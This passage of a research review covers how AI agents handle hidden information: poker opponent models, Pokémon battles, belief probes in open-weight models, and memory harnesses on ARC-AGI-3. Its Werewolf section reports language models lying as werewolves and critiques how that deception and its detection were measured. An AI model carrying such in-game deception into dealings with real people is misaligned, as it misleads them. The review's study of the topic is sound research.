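Hiding the record from a network that had learned to rely on it could exaggerate the difference. But a separate network that never had a record also won little against the training opponents, about 0.03 in Kuhn poker and 0.5 in Leduc, though it also hadn't practiced against weak players. One Kuhn hand reveals so little about a player's style that the agent can hardly adapt without remembering earlier hands.

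Nearly all the weak players had fixed strategies. One of the new Kuhn opponents alternated every 50 hands between playing as a Maniac and folding to every bet. None adapted to the agent, so the experiment doesn't show how the agent would cope with a weak player who learns.

### Poker agents that write notes about each other

In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) tested whether language models build opponent models of this kind in words. Three Claude Sonnet 4 agents played up to 100 hands of Texas Hold'em in each of 20 sessions. The sessions varied in whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on poker strategy, with five sessions for each combination.

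Another copy of the model graded the notes for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others. Level 0 meant no mention of opponents, level 3 meant conditional predictions of an opponent's actions, and level 5 meant reasoning about how an opponent saw the agent. Agents with notes typically reached level 3 within 15 hands, and some reached level 5, while agents without notes stayed at 0 in every session. Lin and Hou conclude that memory is necessary and sufficient for this behavior.

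The design can't show that memory is "necessary". The grader read the memory files, and the agents without memory had instructions not to write any, so those agents would have scored 0 whatever they inferred about their opponents during a hand. The same problem affects the finding that only agents with notes bluffed because they expected a particular opponent to fold, since the definition of such a bluff refers to the agent's opponent model.

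The agents' play is better evidence. Among agents with strategy advice, those with notes followed a simple chart of cautious opening play 67% of the time, compared with 79% for those without, so having notes seems to have changed how they played. It's less clear that the notes were right. Of the 56 descriptions of opponents that Lin and Hou could check, 55.4% pointed in the correct direction, which chance could explain. More emphatic descriptions did tend to be about players who differed more from the table's average. But all three players were copies of one model, so there may have been few real differences to find.

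### Language models with solvers, rules and programs

In *SAGE* (September 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues asked a language model playing Leduc Hold'em to estimate the probability of an opponent's next move. Its estimates for the same situation ranged from 10% to 90%. An agent that updates correctly from such unstable estimates will still reach unreliable conclusions.

The system starts from a precomputed equilibrium strategy. It also estimates how likely the opponent is to be using each of several typical styles of play, averaging an estimate from the whole history with one from recent games so that it can detect changes in style. A language model receives the strategy and these estimates, along with suggestions about what it may have overlooked in similar past situations, and decides whether to depart from the equilibrium.

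The plain model won an average of 0.778 chips per game against six fixed styles of Leduc player. Adding only the equilibrium strategy raised this to 0.953, adding only the belief about styles raised it to 0.928, and the complete system won 1.139. The equilibrium-style solver that Chen and colleagues used for comparison won 0.914. The complete system did less well against other adaptive agents, beating only five of ten in Leduc. It lost almost three chips per game to the version with just the equilibrium strategy. That match lasted only 60 games, but the result fits the theory that any departure from equilibrium gives an opponent something to exploit.

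Full Texas Hold'em is much larger. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) offers a public test against a superhuman program that plays close to an equilibrium. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used this test to compare how models play with a standard prompt and with rules written by expert players. Software selects the rules that apply to the current cards and bets, and it restricts the model to sensible actions. The results below are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

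| Model | Standard prompt | With expert rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −132 ± 25 | −57 ± 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 44 | −80 ± 29 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −170 ± 28 | −87 ± 64 |

Some losses had nothing to do with reading the opponent. In one hand, Opus 4.6 held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, which gave it three of a kind, but it wrote that it had a King and a Queen and had missed everything. An opponent close to equilibrium also has few habits to exploit, so this benchmark mainly measures whether a model avoids its own mistakes. Other systems let the model consult a solver during play. Li, Wang and Huang mention ToolPoker, which does this for the simpler version of Hold'em with fixed bet sizes.

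A language model can also write the game model that a solver uses. In *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026), the language model writes one program for the rules and another that guesses the hidden cards and actions. The system checks each guess by replaying it through the rules and comparing the result with what the player observed. A search program then plans against many such guesses.

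This works much better if the full deals are visible during training. When they are hidden, the model may need hundreds of attempts to get the code right, partly because a wrong program can pass the check. For example, if a game uses a four-sided die but the program rolls a six-sided one, the program can still reproduce every roll the player sees, even though it assigns a third of its probability to fives and sixes, which never come up. Comparing how probable each program makes the observed rolls would reveal the error.

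Public arenas pit language models against each other. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced poker and Werewolf competitions and described poker as a test of inferring hands and adapting to opponents' styles. No single model dominated in Vals AI's *Poker Agent* benchmark. Such rankings don't show how well a player read its opponents. *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026) notes that Game Arena scores only outcomes. It describes a chess variant with a hidden royal piece in which a model could win games even though only 1 of its 62 confident captures hit the right piece.

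### Hidden teams in Pokémon battles

The battling track of the PokéAgent Challenge consists of two-player battles, without the exploration of the main games. Before a battle, each player prepares a team from more than 1,000 species. Much of the opponent's team stays hidden until it comes into play, and both players choose their moves at the same time. A battle lasts roughly 20 to 100 turns, with about nine possible actions on each.

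The agent gradually learns the rival's team from the battle history. A Pokémon can know at most four moves, so once the agent has seen it use four different ones, the agent knows all its moves. Before that, the agent has to guess the rest from the combinations players usually choose. These are good guesses, but a skilled rival may pick an unusual move because opponents won't expect it.

Karten and colleagues faced the same inference problem when they assembled training data. Public recordings show battles as a spectator sees them, without either player's private information. They inferred the missing parts of the teams to recreate what each player knew, and produced more than four million battle records from a player's point of view. If a Pokémon fainted before using all its moves, the recording doesn't determine the unused ones, so their reconstruction can only be a plausible guess.

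More than 100 teams entered the challenge's two tracks in 2025. In battles, specialized systems based on reinforcement learning or search beat language models, even though the language models had a text description of the battle and help looking ahead. The strongest of the organizers' own agents could compete with top human players but weren't superhuman. Karten and colleagues think the difficulty is turning what language models have learned about Pokémon from text into good decisions over many turns. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hidden information, because the specialized systems had also practiced on millions of battles, which would help them even if both teams were visible.

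### Telling lies and catching them in Werewolf

Werewolf players can say anything, unlike card players, who can reveal only what the rules allow. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) reports 100 games in which language models played two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a seer and a doctor who can protect one player each night. After every public statement, the speaker privately recorded whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged whether it was.

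Of the 100 games, the werewolves won 70, the villagers won 10, and 20 ended without a winner. The paper concludes that models deceive more easily than they detect deception. It reports that werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of turns and that 71–73% of the statements flagged by other players were deceptive.

These figures are hard to rely on. The paper's abstract gives a total of 7,320 statements, but its results section covers 324, of which speakers labeled 69.4% as deceptive. If about 70% of statements are deceptive, a player who flags statements at random will be right about 70% of the time, so a precision of 71–73% shows almost no skill. Scores on another measure, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, were between 0.55 and 0.58.

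The labels are also problematic because only the speaker decided what counted as deception. Villagers labeled 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive, and werewolves labeled 56 of 74. The villagers often chose this label because they had hedged or left something out. A player who spotted every statement labeled deceptive would still have learned little about who the werewolves were.

Withholding information also made honest players look suspicious. Average suspicion of the seer was 57.2% before it revealed what it had learned and 48.5% afterwards. Other players can't tell the seer from a werewolf by silence alone, because the seer stays quiet to avoid becoming a target and a werewolf does so to avoid exposure. *WOLF* therefore gives fairly good evidence that these models were poor at detecting deception, but much weaker evidence about how well they deceived others.

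### Do such agents understand other minds?

Lin and Hou leave open whether their agents understand other players or only behave as if they did. They argue that the results matter either way, because the opponent models appeared without prompting, depended on memory and changed the agents' play. The claim about prompting is doubtful, since the agents given no strategy advice were still told to track their opponents. Critics of earlier theory-of-mind tests, whom Lin and Hou cite, suspect that models repeat patterns from their training text. Poker books are full of remarks about tight players and what an opponent thinks of you, so an agent's note of that kind could be a stock phrase.

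Winning money from a weak player doesn't show that an agent can infer the player's intent. To exploit a Maniac in Kuhn poker, an agent needs to know only how often the Maniac bets each card. The network in *AlphaExploitem* learned to adjust to its opponents from cards and bets alone, and these adjustments carried over to opponents it had never played, but few people would say that it understands what a Maniac is thinking.

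A harder test would use two opponents with identical betting records, only one of whom has seen the agent bluff. An agent that tracks only betting frequencies would predict the same behavior from both, while an agent that tracks what each opponent knows would expect the one who saw the bluff to call more often. If the agent also made the right prediction in an unfamiliar game, remembered poker advice would be unlikely to explain its success.

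Someone who doubts that the agent understands anything could still reply that it only calculated what each player had seen. If understanding and calculation led to the same move in every situation, further games couldn't answer that objection, for the same reason that no player can tell whether a Repel counter runs up or down.

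## Do language models form beliefs about hidden state and act on them?

Suppose a language model plays the tiger problem, hears one growl from the left and opens the right-hand door. This move has a positive expected reward only if the probability that the tiger is on the left is above 0.91, and after one growl that probability is only 0.85. The move alone doesn't show whether the model overestimated the probability or estimated it correctly and then chose badly.

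Researchers can measure a model's belief in three ways. They can ask the model for a probability, but the answer may not match what the model computes when it chooses a move. They can infer the belief from the move, but this assumes that the model chooses well. Or they can look for the belief in the model's internal representations, the activations that its layers produce as it reads the prompt.

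This third method usually uses a linear probe. Researchers run the model on many games in which they know the hidden fact, and record the activations just before each move. Without changing the model, they then fit weights so that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the fact, and test those weights on new games. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the fact, but the model may not use it.

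### Why a network that predicts text might hold beliefs

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a process with hidden states generates a sequence, a network that predicts the whole continuation well must distinguish between histories that lead to different predictions.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They generated the training sequences from simple processes, so they could calculate the correct belief after any sequence. A belief over two states, as in the tiger problem, is a point on a line, and a belief over three is a point in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state.

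For one three-state process, the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The network saw only tokens during training, but afterwards a linear map from its activations to the triangle of possible beliefs reproduced the fractal. In another process, some beliefs give the same probabilities for the next token but different probabilities for later ones. These beliefs were also distinct in the activations, although the information was spread over several layers.

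*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later examined how a transformer computes such beliefs. Bayes' rule updates a belief one observation at a time, but a transformer's attention layers process earlier tokens in parallel. The researchers found that the first attention layer computes an approximate version of the update and that later layers refine it.

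These networks trained on long samples from one small process and took no actions. The results show that predicting tokens can produce beliefs, but a large language model that is given a new game in its prompt might not form them.

### What probes found in three games

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu looked for beliefs in three larger models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Researchers can read these models' activations because their weights are published.

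The first game was a repeated matrix game. Two players choose A or B at the same time, and a table in the prompt shows how many points each combination gives. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to infer from up to 30 earlier rounds. The second was an enlarged version of Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting. The third was The Chameleon, in which four players see a list of 16 words. Three of them know which word is the secret word. The fourth, the chameleon, doesn't and has to hide this. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is.

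The researchers compared estimates from the models' activations with the models' own answers on five targets. Trained probes were more accurate than the answers on four: the opponent's probabilities in the matrix game, that game's equilibrium (which can be calculated from the payoff table), an opponent's card, and the identity of the chameleon. The models' answers were more accurate on the fifth, the secret word, but there the researchers used a weaker method than a trained probe. They measured how closely the activations resembled the model's own representation of each candidate word.

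Sobotka and colleagues use "belief" for whatever a probe can decode, whether or not the model acts on it. They call how far this belief falls short of the hidden fact the "observation-belief gap".

### Does a probe read the model's inference or make its own?

If the activations only stored the opponent's past moves, a probe could learn to count them, and its success would show little about the model. To test this, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear predictor directly on the payoffs and moves in the prompt. They ran this control only for Llama in matrix games.

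The predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or identifying which of two described types of opponent Llama was facing. The probe did much better on both. A weighted sum of the raw numbers can't give either answer, so Llama must have done part of the calculation. But the predictor came close to the probe in estimating the opponent's probabilities, because this takes little more than counting. The comparison is therefore much weaker evidence that Llama inferred those probabilities.

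The comparison with the models' own answers also favors the probe. The researchers chose each opponent's probability of playing A at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If an opponent has played A twice in two rounds, the best estimate of that probability is 75%, not 100%. A probe can learn to make this adjustment from thousands of training games, but the model's prompt leaves out how the researchers chose the opponents. Some of the observation-belief gap may come from this difference in information.

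### Why later evidence changes the belief too little

In one version of the matrix game, the prompt describes two possible types of opponent. In an example from the paper, the first type plays A 28% of the time and the second plays it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the model should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63 ÷ 0.28 = 2.25, whether it is the first round or the fifteenth.

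Sobotka and colleagues compared the changes in each model's decoded belief with the changes that Bayes' rule requires. Llama's early changes were about the right size. Its later ones still tended to go in the right direction but were too small. By round 10, the correlation between the actual and correct changes had fallen to less than half its initial value. In poker and The Chameleon, this happened by the third turn. At first, stated beliefs followed Bayes' rule less closely than decoded ones, and they deteriorated too.

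After 15 rounds, a probe could recover the opponent's first and most recent moves from Llama's activations more easily than those in the middle. The researchers warn that an opponent could exploit this by cooperating early, cheating in the middle rounds, and cooperating again near the end.

### Good beliefs and poor moves

The researchers also calculated the best action in each matrix game, assuming the decoded belief was correct. In about 95% of games, this action would have earned more on average than the model's own play. This is their main evidence for a belief-action gap, a failure to turn available information into good choices.

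The 95% figure shows how often the models could have done better, but not by how much. The calculation uses the probability the model gives each action, so a game counts as an improvement even if the model would have chosen the better action 99% of the time. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded belief would have closed 96.2% of the remaining gap.

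Some of this loss has causes other than misusing a belief. The payoffs were random, and in half of such tables one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that chooses the worse action there has failed to compare numbers in its prompt. Llama also preferred the letter A. It often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best action, but gave B a much lower probability when B was best. Llama still preferred A when the researchers listed B first.

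To test whether the decoded belief affects a model's choices, the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, which should push the model towards a particular belief. In matrix games, this moved choices in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance. Writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' choices more but didn't consistently raise their payoffs.

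In one test, the models played best in the version where probes found the least accurate beliefs about the opponent's type. The prompt in this harder version gave payoff tables for two types of opponent, and to identify the type, the models would have had to calculate how each would play. Llama still chose the best action 94% of the time. It may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without first working out the type.

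These three models had to reply with a short action and no written reasoning. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, showed little of the preference for particular letters, and their stated beliefs stayed closer to Bayes' rule for longer. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning, but acting on its stated beliefs would have raised its expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two actions, compared with 28.1% of games with three.

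### Confidence about a piece that can change

In the matrix games, the models could learn the opponent's fixed probabilities. Joshi studied a harder case, the chess variant with a hidden royal piece. A player wins by capturing the enemy piece that holds royal status. From the fourth turn, each player can secretly transfer that status to another piece, then must wait 15 moves before transferring it again. On every turn, the model gave its move and listed the squares where the enemy royal piece might be, with a probability for each.

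Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite played 80 scored games against a fixed program. The 62 captures mentioned earlier are those in which it had given the captured piece at least a 50% chance of being royal. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 31 of the captured pieces would have been royal on average, but only one was.

This result shows overconfidence, because a player without useful evidence should spread its probabilities widely. It doesn't show that the model missed available clues. Joshi built a tracker with access to the game's internal state, and once transfers were possible, even this couldn't reliably beat an equal guess among the opponent's remaining pieces. Joshi evaluated the guesses using the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A wrong guess at 80% therefore carries a penalty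 of 0.64, compared with 0.0025 for a wrong guess at 5%. In the first batch of games, Gemini scored 0.1445 on its captures, compared with 0.0203 for equal guesses.

The stated beliefs also seem to have had little effect on the captures. When the model had named at least two possible squares, it captured on one of them 26.4% of the time, compared with about 29% expected by chance. It probably made most captures for ordinary chess reasons. In one game, the model assigned probabilities of 70% and 20% to two squares and none to a third, then captured the piece on the third and won because that piece happened to be royal.

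Flash-Lite is unusually overconfident and had the worst calibration of 15 models on another benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro hit the royal piece in four of eight confident captures and GPT-5 mini in two of 14, but these samples are too small for a reliable comparison.

### Predicting an opponent, responding and winning

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) separates three abilities that a final score combines: predicting an opponent, choosing a good response and earning points. The game is a simple form of hide-and-seek in which two players choose 0 or 1 at the same time for 50 rounds. The seeker gains a point when the choices match and loses one when they don't, and the hider's points are the reverse.

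The opponents are programs. The simplest learns how often the agent chooses each number, and more advanced ones also model how the agent learns about them. The researchers can read two hidden values from each program: the choice it predicts the agent will make and the probability of its own next choice.

An agent can play this game well with poor predictions, because any forecast above 50% leads to the same response. Training Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good choices raised its payoff against an advanced opponent. But on six recorded matches, the trained model's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for answering 50% every time.

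Xie and colleagues then tested whether GPT-5.4 would act better if given a correct belief. They had it estimate what the opponent expected, then replaced that estimate with the true value. Over the same 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the best action 66.7% of the time with its own estimate and 96.3% with the true value, and its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015. In a separate test on 24 matches, its estimates of the opponent's expectation had an error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 error from always guessing 50%.

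GPT-5.4 was therefore much better at using this belief than at inferring it, although the supplied number made the decision easy. If the program that hides predicts that the agent will choose 1, it will tend to choose 0, so a one-line rule could exploit the number.

The open-weight models in the matrix games had nearly the opposite problem, since they held useful information but acted on it poorly. The results probably differ because GPT-5.4 could reason before it answered, and because its opponents kept adapting, so counting their past choices was not enough.

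Smaller models also depend on being told about the opponent. After training to forecast the opponent's choices, Qwen2.5-7B had an error of 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it didn't. Leaving these details out of half of the training examples reduced the error by about a third on new matches where the prompt also lacked them. Forecasts improved for the more advanced opponents but got worse for the simplest one.

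### Giving the model an explicit belief

Developers can also keep the belief in separate software and show it to the model. Chattopadhayay and Halder's Belief-State Engine gives the model exact probabilities in place of the history. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) let the model look up where an object is likely to be. The Werewolf system in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* adds estimates of the other players' roles to the prompt.

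| System | What it stores | How it updates the belief | What its designers must know | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhayay and Halder | A probability for every state | Bayes' rule | All states, and the probability of every transition and observation | 95% success in the tiger problem, up from 80%; no clear gain in a second task |
| Kumar and colleagues | Observed facts, and a probability for each possible location of an object | Rules remove locations that the agent has searched | Where the game can place each object | Better scores in fewer steps in three text games |
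| *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* | A probability for each role of each player | Hand-set weights for claims, votes and other events | The rules, and what each event suggests about roles | The villagers' side won 39% of games, up from 20.5% |

Chattopadhayay and Halder hide the history from the language model because it may respond differently to two histories that lead to the same belief, such as "left" and "left, left, right" in the tiger problem. In their test, GPT-4o received one report before its first decision. When it saw only that report, or kept its own notes in ordinary language, it opened a door immediately in all 40 games. When it saw the exact probabilities, it listened 1.45 more times on average and won 38 games instead of 32. In a second run with the same settings, it won only 21 of 25 games (84%), so the true gain may be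 smaller.

In the second task, the agent attacked a network of six computers, each either vulnerable or secure, which gives 64 possible states. The average return was −2.8 with exact probabilities and 7.9 with the model's own notes, but the results varied so much that neither method was clearly better.

Kumar and colleagues' software requires less information about the environment. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, it starts by assigning equal probability to every place the game could have put an object. If there are ten such places and the agent finds three empty, the probability for each of the other seven rises from 10% to about 14%. When the model queries the object's location, the software lists the remaining places and their probabilities.

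Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all did better when given both this belief and a check for invalid actions. Sonnet gained little in the two games it already played well and much more in BabyAI, where the agent moves through a grid with a limited field of view. For Llama and Qwen3, the belief also helped more than a memory of what the agent had already seen.

The comparison with memory doesn't isolate the value of tracking uncertainty, because the belief also contains facts about the game that the memory lacks. In one task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that the game had placed in the garbage can. Without the belief, Sonnet used up its steps searching many places, including some where the game never puts eggs. With the belief, it received a list of possible places and eventually checked the garbage can.

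In another experiment, Kumar and colleagues changed ALFWorld so that objects were much more likely to be in some places than in others. Agents that received only the list of possible places did about as well by the end as those that also received the probabilities, but they took longer to find the objects.

In the Werewolf system, each event changes the estimated odds of a player's role by an amount that depends on the type of event, the role it points to and how credible the speaker seems. With these estimates, the villagers' side won almost twice as often over 200 paired games, and the witch, who can poison one player, made fewer fatal mistakes. But the players' actions matched those recommended on the basis of the beliefs only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. The researchers therefore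 don't attribute the gain to the content of the beliefs.

Other systems rely more on language models. According to Kumar and colleagues, Belief Memory stores several competing conclusions with a probability for each, and updates them as evidence arrives. An agent could then keep both "the key is in the cellar" and "the guard has the key" until it learns more. Agent-BRACE uses one model to list claims with a degree of certainty for each, and another to choose actions based on that list instead of the full history. Joshi notes that its training optimizes these beliefs for success at the task, so a claim labeled highly certain isn't necessarily likely to be true.

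## How much does it matter what the agent is allowed to remember?

Two agents can see identical frames and still face different problems if only one of them keeps its earlier reasoning. Suppose both are playing the game ls20 and have touched the pattern-changing tile four times. One agent remembers its conclusion that rotating a pattern also rotates its successor. The other has only its list of moves and the resulting frames, so it has to work out the rule again before every move.

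If the harness discards this agent's reasoning, the agent can in principle redo the work and derive the rule again from the same moves and frames. But if the harness also drops the oldest moves, the agent loses information that it can't recover by reasoning. In practice, reasoning can also contain things that the moves don't show, such as a half-finished plan or the purpose of an odd test move.

### Two settings that tripled a score

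With the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games, a set of 55 that ARC Prize keeps unpublished for testing models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the model's difficulty to the harness. After each action, the harness deleted the private reasoning the model had written before replying. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but the harness dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, a frame takes 4,096 characters, so at most 42 frames would fit.

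OpenAI ran Sol again on the 25 public games with two settings it also uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. One kept the private reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaced an overlong conversation with a summary. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as many output tokens. It completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same scale.

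Sol needed fewer tokens because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each action. It also got better at learning during a game. OpenAI adds that dropping old messages one at a time keeps the context window (the text a model can take in at once) nearly full for much of a run, which can slightly reduce performance.

OpenAI doesn't report separate scores for each setting, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 25-point gain. The public games are also easier than the semi-private ones, so comparing 38.3% with 7.8% is misleading.

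Memory explains only part of what a harness can add. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that Sol scored 95.35% on the same public games with Schema, their program-writing harness. But they ran some games twice and kept the better result.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without its reasoning

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes ARC Prize's September 2026 test of the model on the semi-private games with two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The first column below shows reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it replies.

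| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |

With the Standard harness, more effort raised the score by 24 points and narrowed the gap to the adapter. This is consistent with extra thinking partly replacing the discarded reasoning, either by deriving it again or by producing better notes. With the adapter, more effort barely changed the score. Higher effort also lowered the total cost with both harnesses, because Astra finished the games in fewer actions and so needed fewer model calls.

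Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". At that setting there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the adapter's benefit may come from how it keeps and compacts the rest of the conversation. On the 167 combinations of game and effort level that both harnesses solved, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster.

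The headline of Constantin's article overstates the harness's effect. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, so changing the model added 55 points. Switching Astra to the adapter at the same effort added another 36. As Constantin points out, the widely repeated comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% combines the two changes.

Newer models show the same pattern. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

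| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's list of results, which doesn't name the harness. The list shows the adapter scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the Fable 5.2 figure is probably an adapter score too.

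The choice of harness changes the ranking. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points with the Standard harness but ranks behind both Astra models with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they hardly distinguish these models, while the Standard scores span 31 points.

### Should the test supply the memory?

When the benchmark launched in March 2026, ARC Prize refused to use harnesses for its official leaderboard. Every model received the same short prompt and no tools, and its replies, but not its private reasoning, carried over to later turns. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the benchmark should measure a model's general intelligence, and that a harness can raise the score through its designers' intelligence. The paper compares a model taking the official test to a person who walks into a testing center without preparation or outside tools. To show how little a score on the public games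 might mean, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. The Decoder reports that François Chollet, the benchmark's designer, similarly argued that true artificial general intelligence shouldn't need task-specific guidance when ordinary people manage without it.

ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses and had them look at only three games while building, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested the harnesses on the full public set. In a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

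The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could read the frames well enough to play, given the right strategy. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses don't carry over from games their designers have seen to games they haven't. The two examples don't support this well, because neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked with. The harness helped greatly in TR87 and not at all in BP35, so its benefits weren't confined to familiar games.

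OpenAI objected that discarding a model's memory handicaps it. The company trains its models to reason before they act and to keep that reasoning in the conversation, and deploys them the same way. A harness that deletes the reasoning therefore tests the model under conditions that most users never encounter. OpenAI recommends comparing models with evaluations that retain reasoning and use compaction.

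According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it avoids provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The article also mentions a dispute over whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had. If so, the standardized test did not treat the two companies' models equally.

OpenAI has the better argument about retained reasoning. A person at the testing center has no tools, but doesn't forget every thought after each move. Retained reasoning and compaction contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3, so the objection to handcrafted strategies doesn't apply to them. ARC Prize's concern about fair comparison is harder to answer. Each company builds its own memory system, and ARC Prize calls the reasoning that the adapter preserves "opaque", so outsiders can't easily check whether two adapters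 give their models the same amount of help.

ARC Prize has since changed its policy, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now defines and accepts results from both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter. Results from specialized harnesses still go on a separate community leaderboard, where teams report their own scores. The new policy fits a prediction in *ARC-AGI-3* that the most general ideas from harness research would end up in the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had.

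A Standard score measures how well a model plays when it has to decide what to write down for itself. An adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory system its developer built, which is more relevant to someone who plans to use that product. A community leaderboard score measures a model together with its designers' ideas about this type of game. No score measures the model alone, since even the original harness involved a choice about memory. It kept recent frames, moves and replies but deleted the private reasoning.

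### A complete log that the agent can search

An agent that relies on notes or summaries has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this decision by keeping everything. Faisal reports that the paper won first place in the paper track of ARC Prize 2026.

After each action, PRO-LONG adds an entry to a text file. The entry gives the action's number, the level, the attempt, the score, a summary of the agent's plan, the action itself and the resulting grid. The file can grow to more than 320,000 lines, far too long for the model to read at once, so the agent searches it with ordinary text tools or short Python programs. For example, it can find its most important moves by listing every action after which the score changed.

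Fox and colleagues tested a coding agent with and without a full log of its actions. Without the log, the agent could still write notes and save frames in files, and its recent conversation stayed in the context window. With a limit of 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games with the log and 24.0% without it. The log also helped Opus 4.6 and Fable 5, with gains of 15.7 to 21.0 points across the three models. A log that kept only the last 25 actions helped less than the full one.

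GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, which OpenAI says uses both retained reasoning and compaction, so the log seems to add something those settings don't provide. The next comparison shows how much the benefit depends on the agent's tools.

| What GPT-5.5 had | Score |
|---|---|
| Log, and a tool for reading files | 23.1% |
| The same, plus text search | 27.2% |
| The same, plus Python | 38.3% |
| The same, plus tools for writing and editing files | 41.2% |
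| All of these tools, but no log | 24.0% |

An agent that could only read the log did no better than one with all the tools and no log. A complete record helps little if the agent can't find the relevant entries. Python made the largest difference, but the agents also used it to simulate games and search for routes, so better access to memory explains only part of that gain.

With the log, the agent barely needed its own notes. When the researchers wiped its files before every call to the model, its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7% with the log, but from 24.0% to 19.9% without it. The log also kept frequent compaction from hurting the agent's score. When the researchers lowered the compaction threshold from 244,000 to 64,000 tokens, the agent with the log scored 44.3%, within the margin of error of its usual score. The agent without the log got steadily worse as the threshold fell. The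 researchers ran each lower threshold only once, but Kimi K3, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern.

The log helped more in some games than in others. Both agents did well in sb26 and cd82, where the current grid shows most of what the player needs to know. In m0r0, a maze game in which the player moves two blocks at once, the agent with the log scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without it averaged 34.2%. The agent with the log had written a program that modelled the game, added a variable for the state of a switch and found routes of more than 50 actions. Fox and colleagues conclude that the log helps most when the current grid doesn't determine how the game works. But sb26 and cd82 were also the shortest games that the agents consistently completed, so the agent without the log may have done well in them because it had less to remember.

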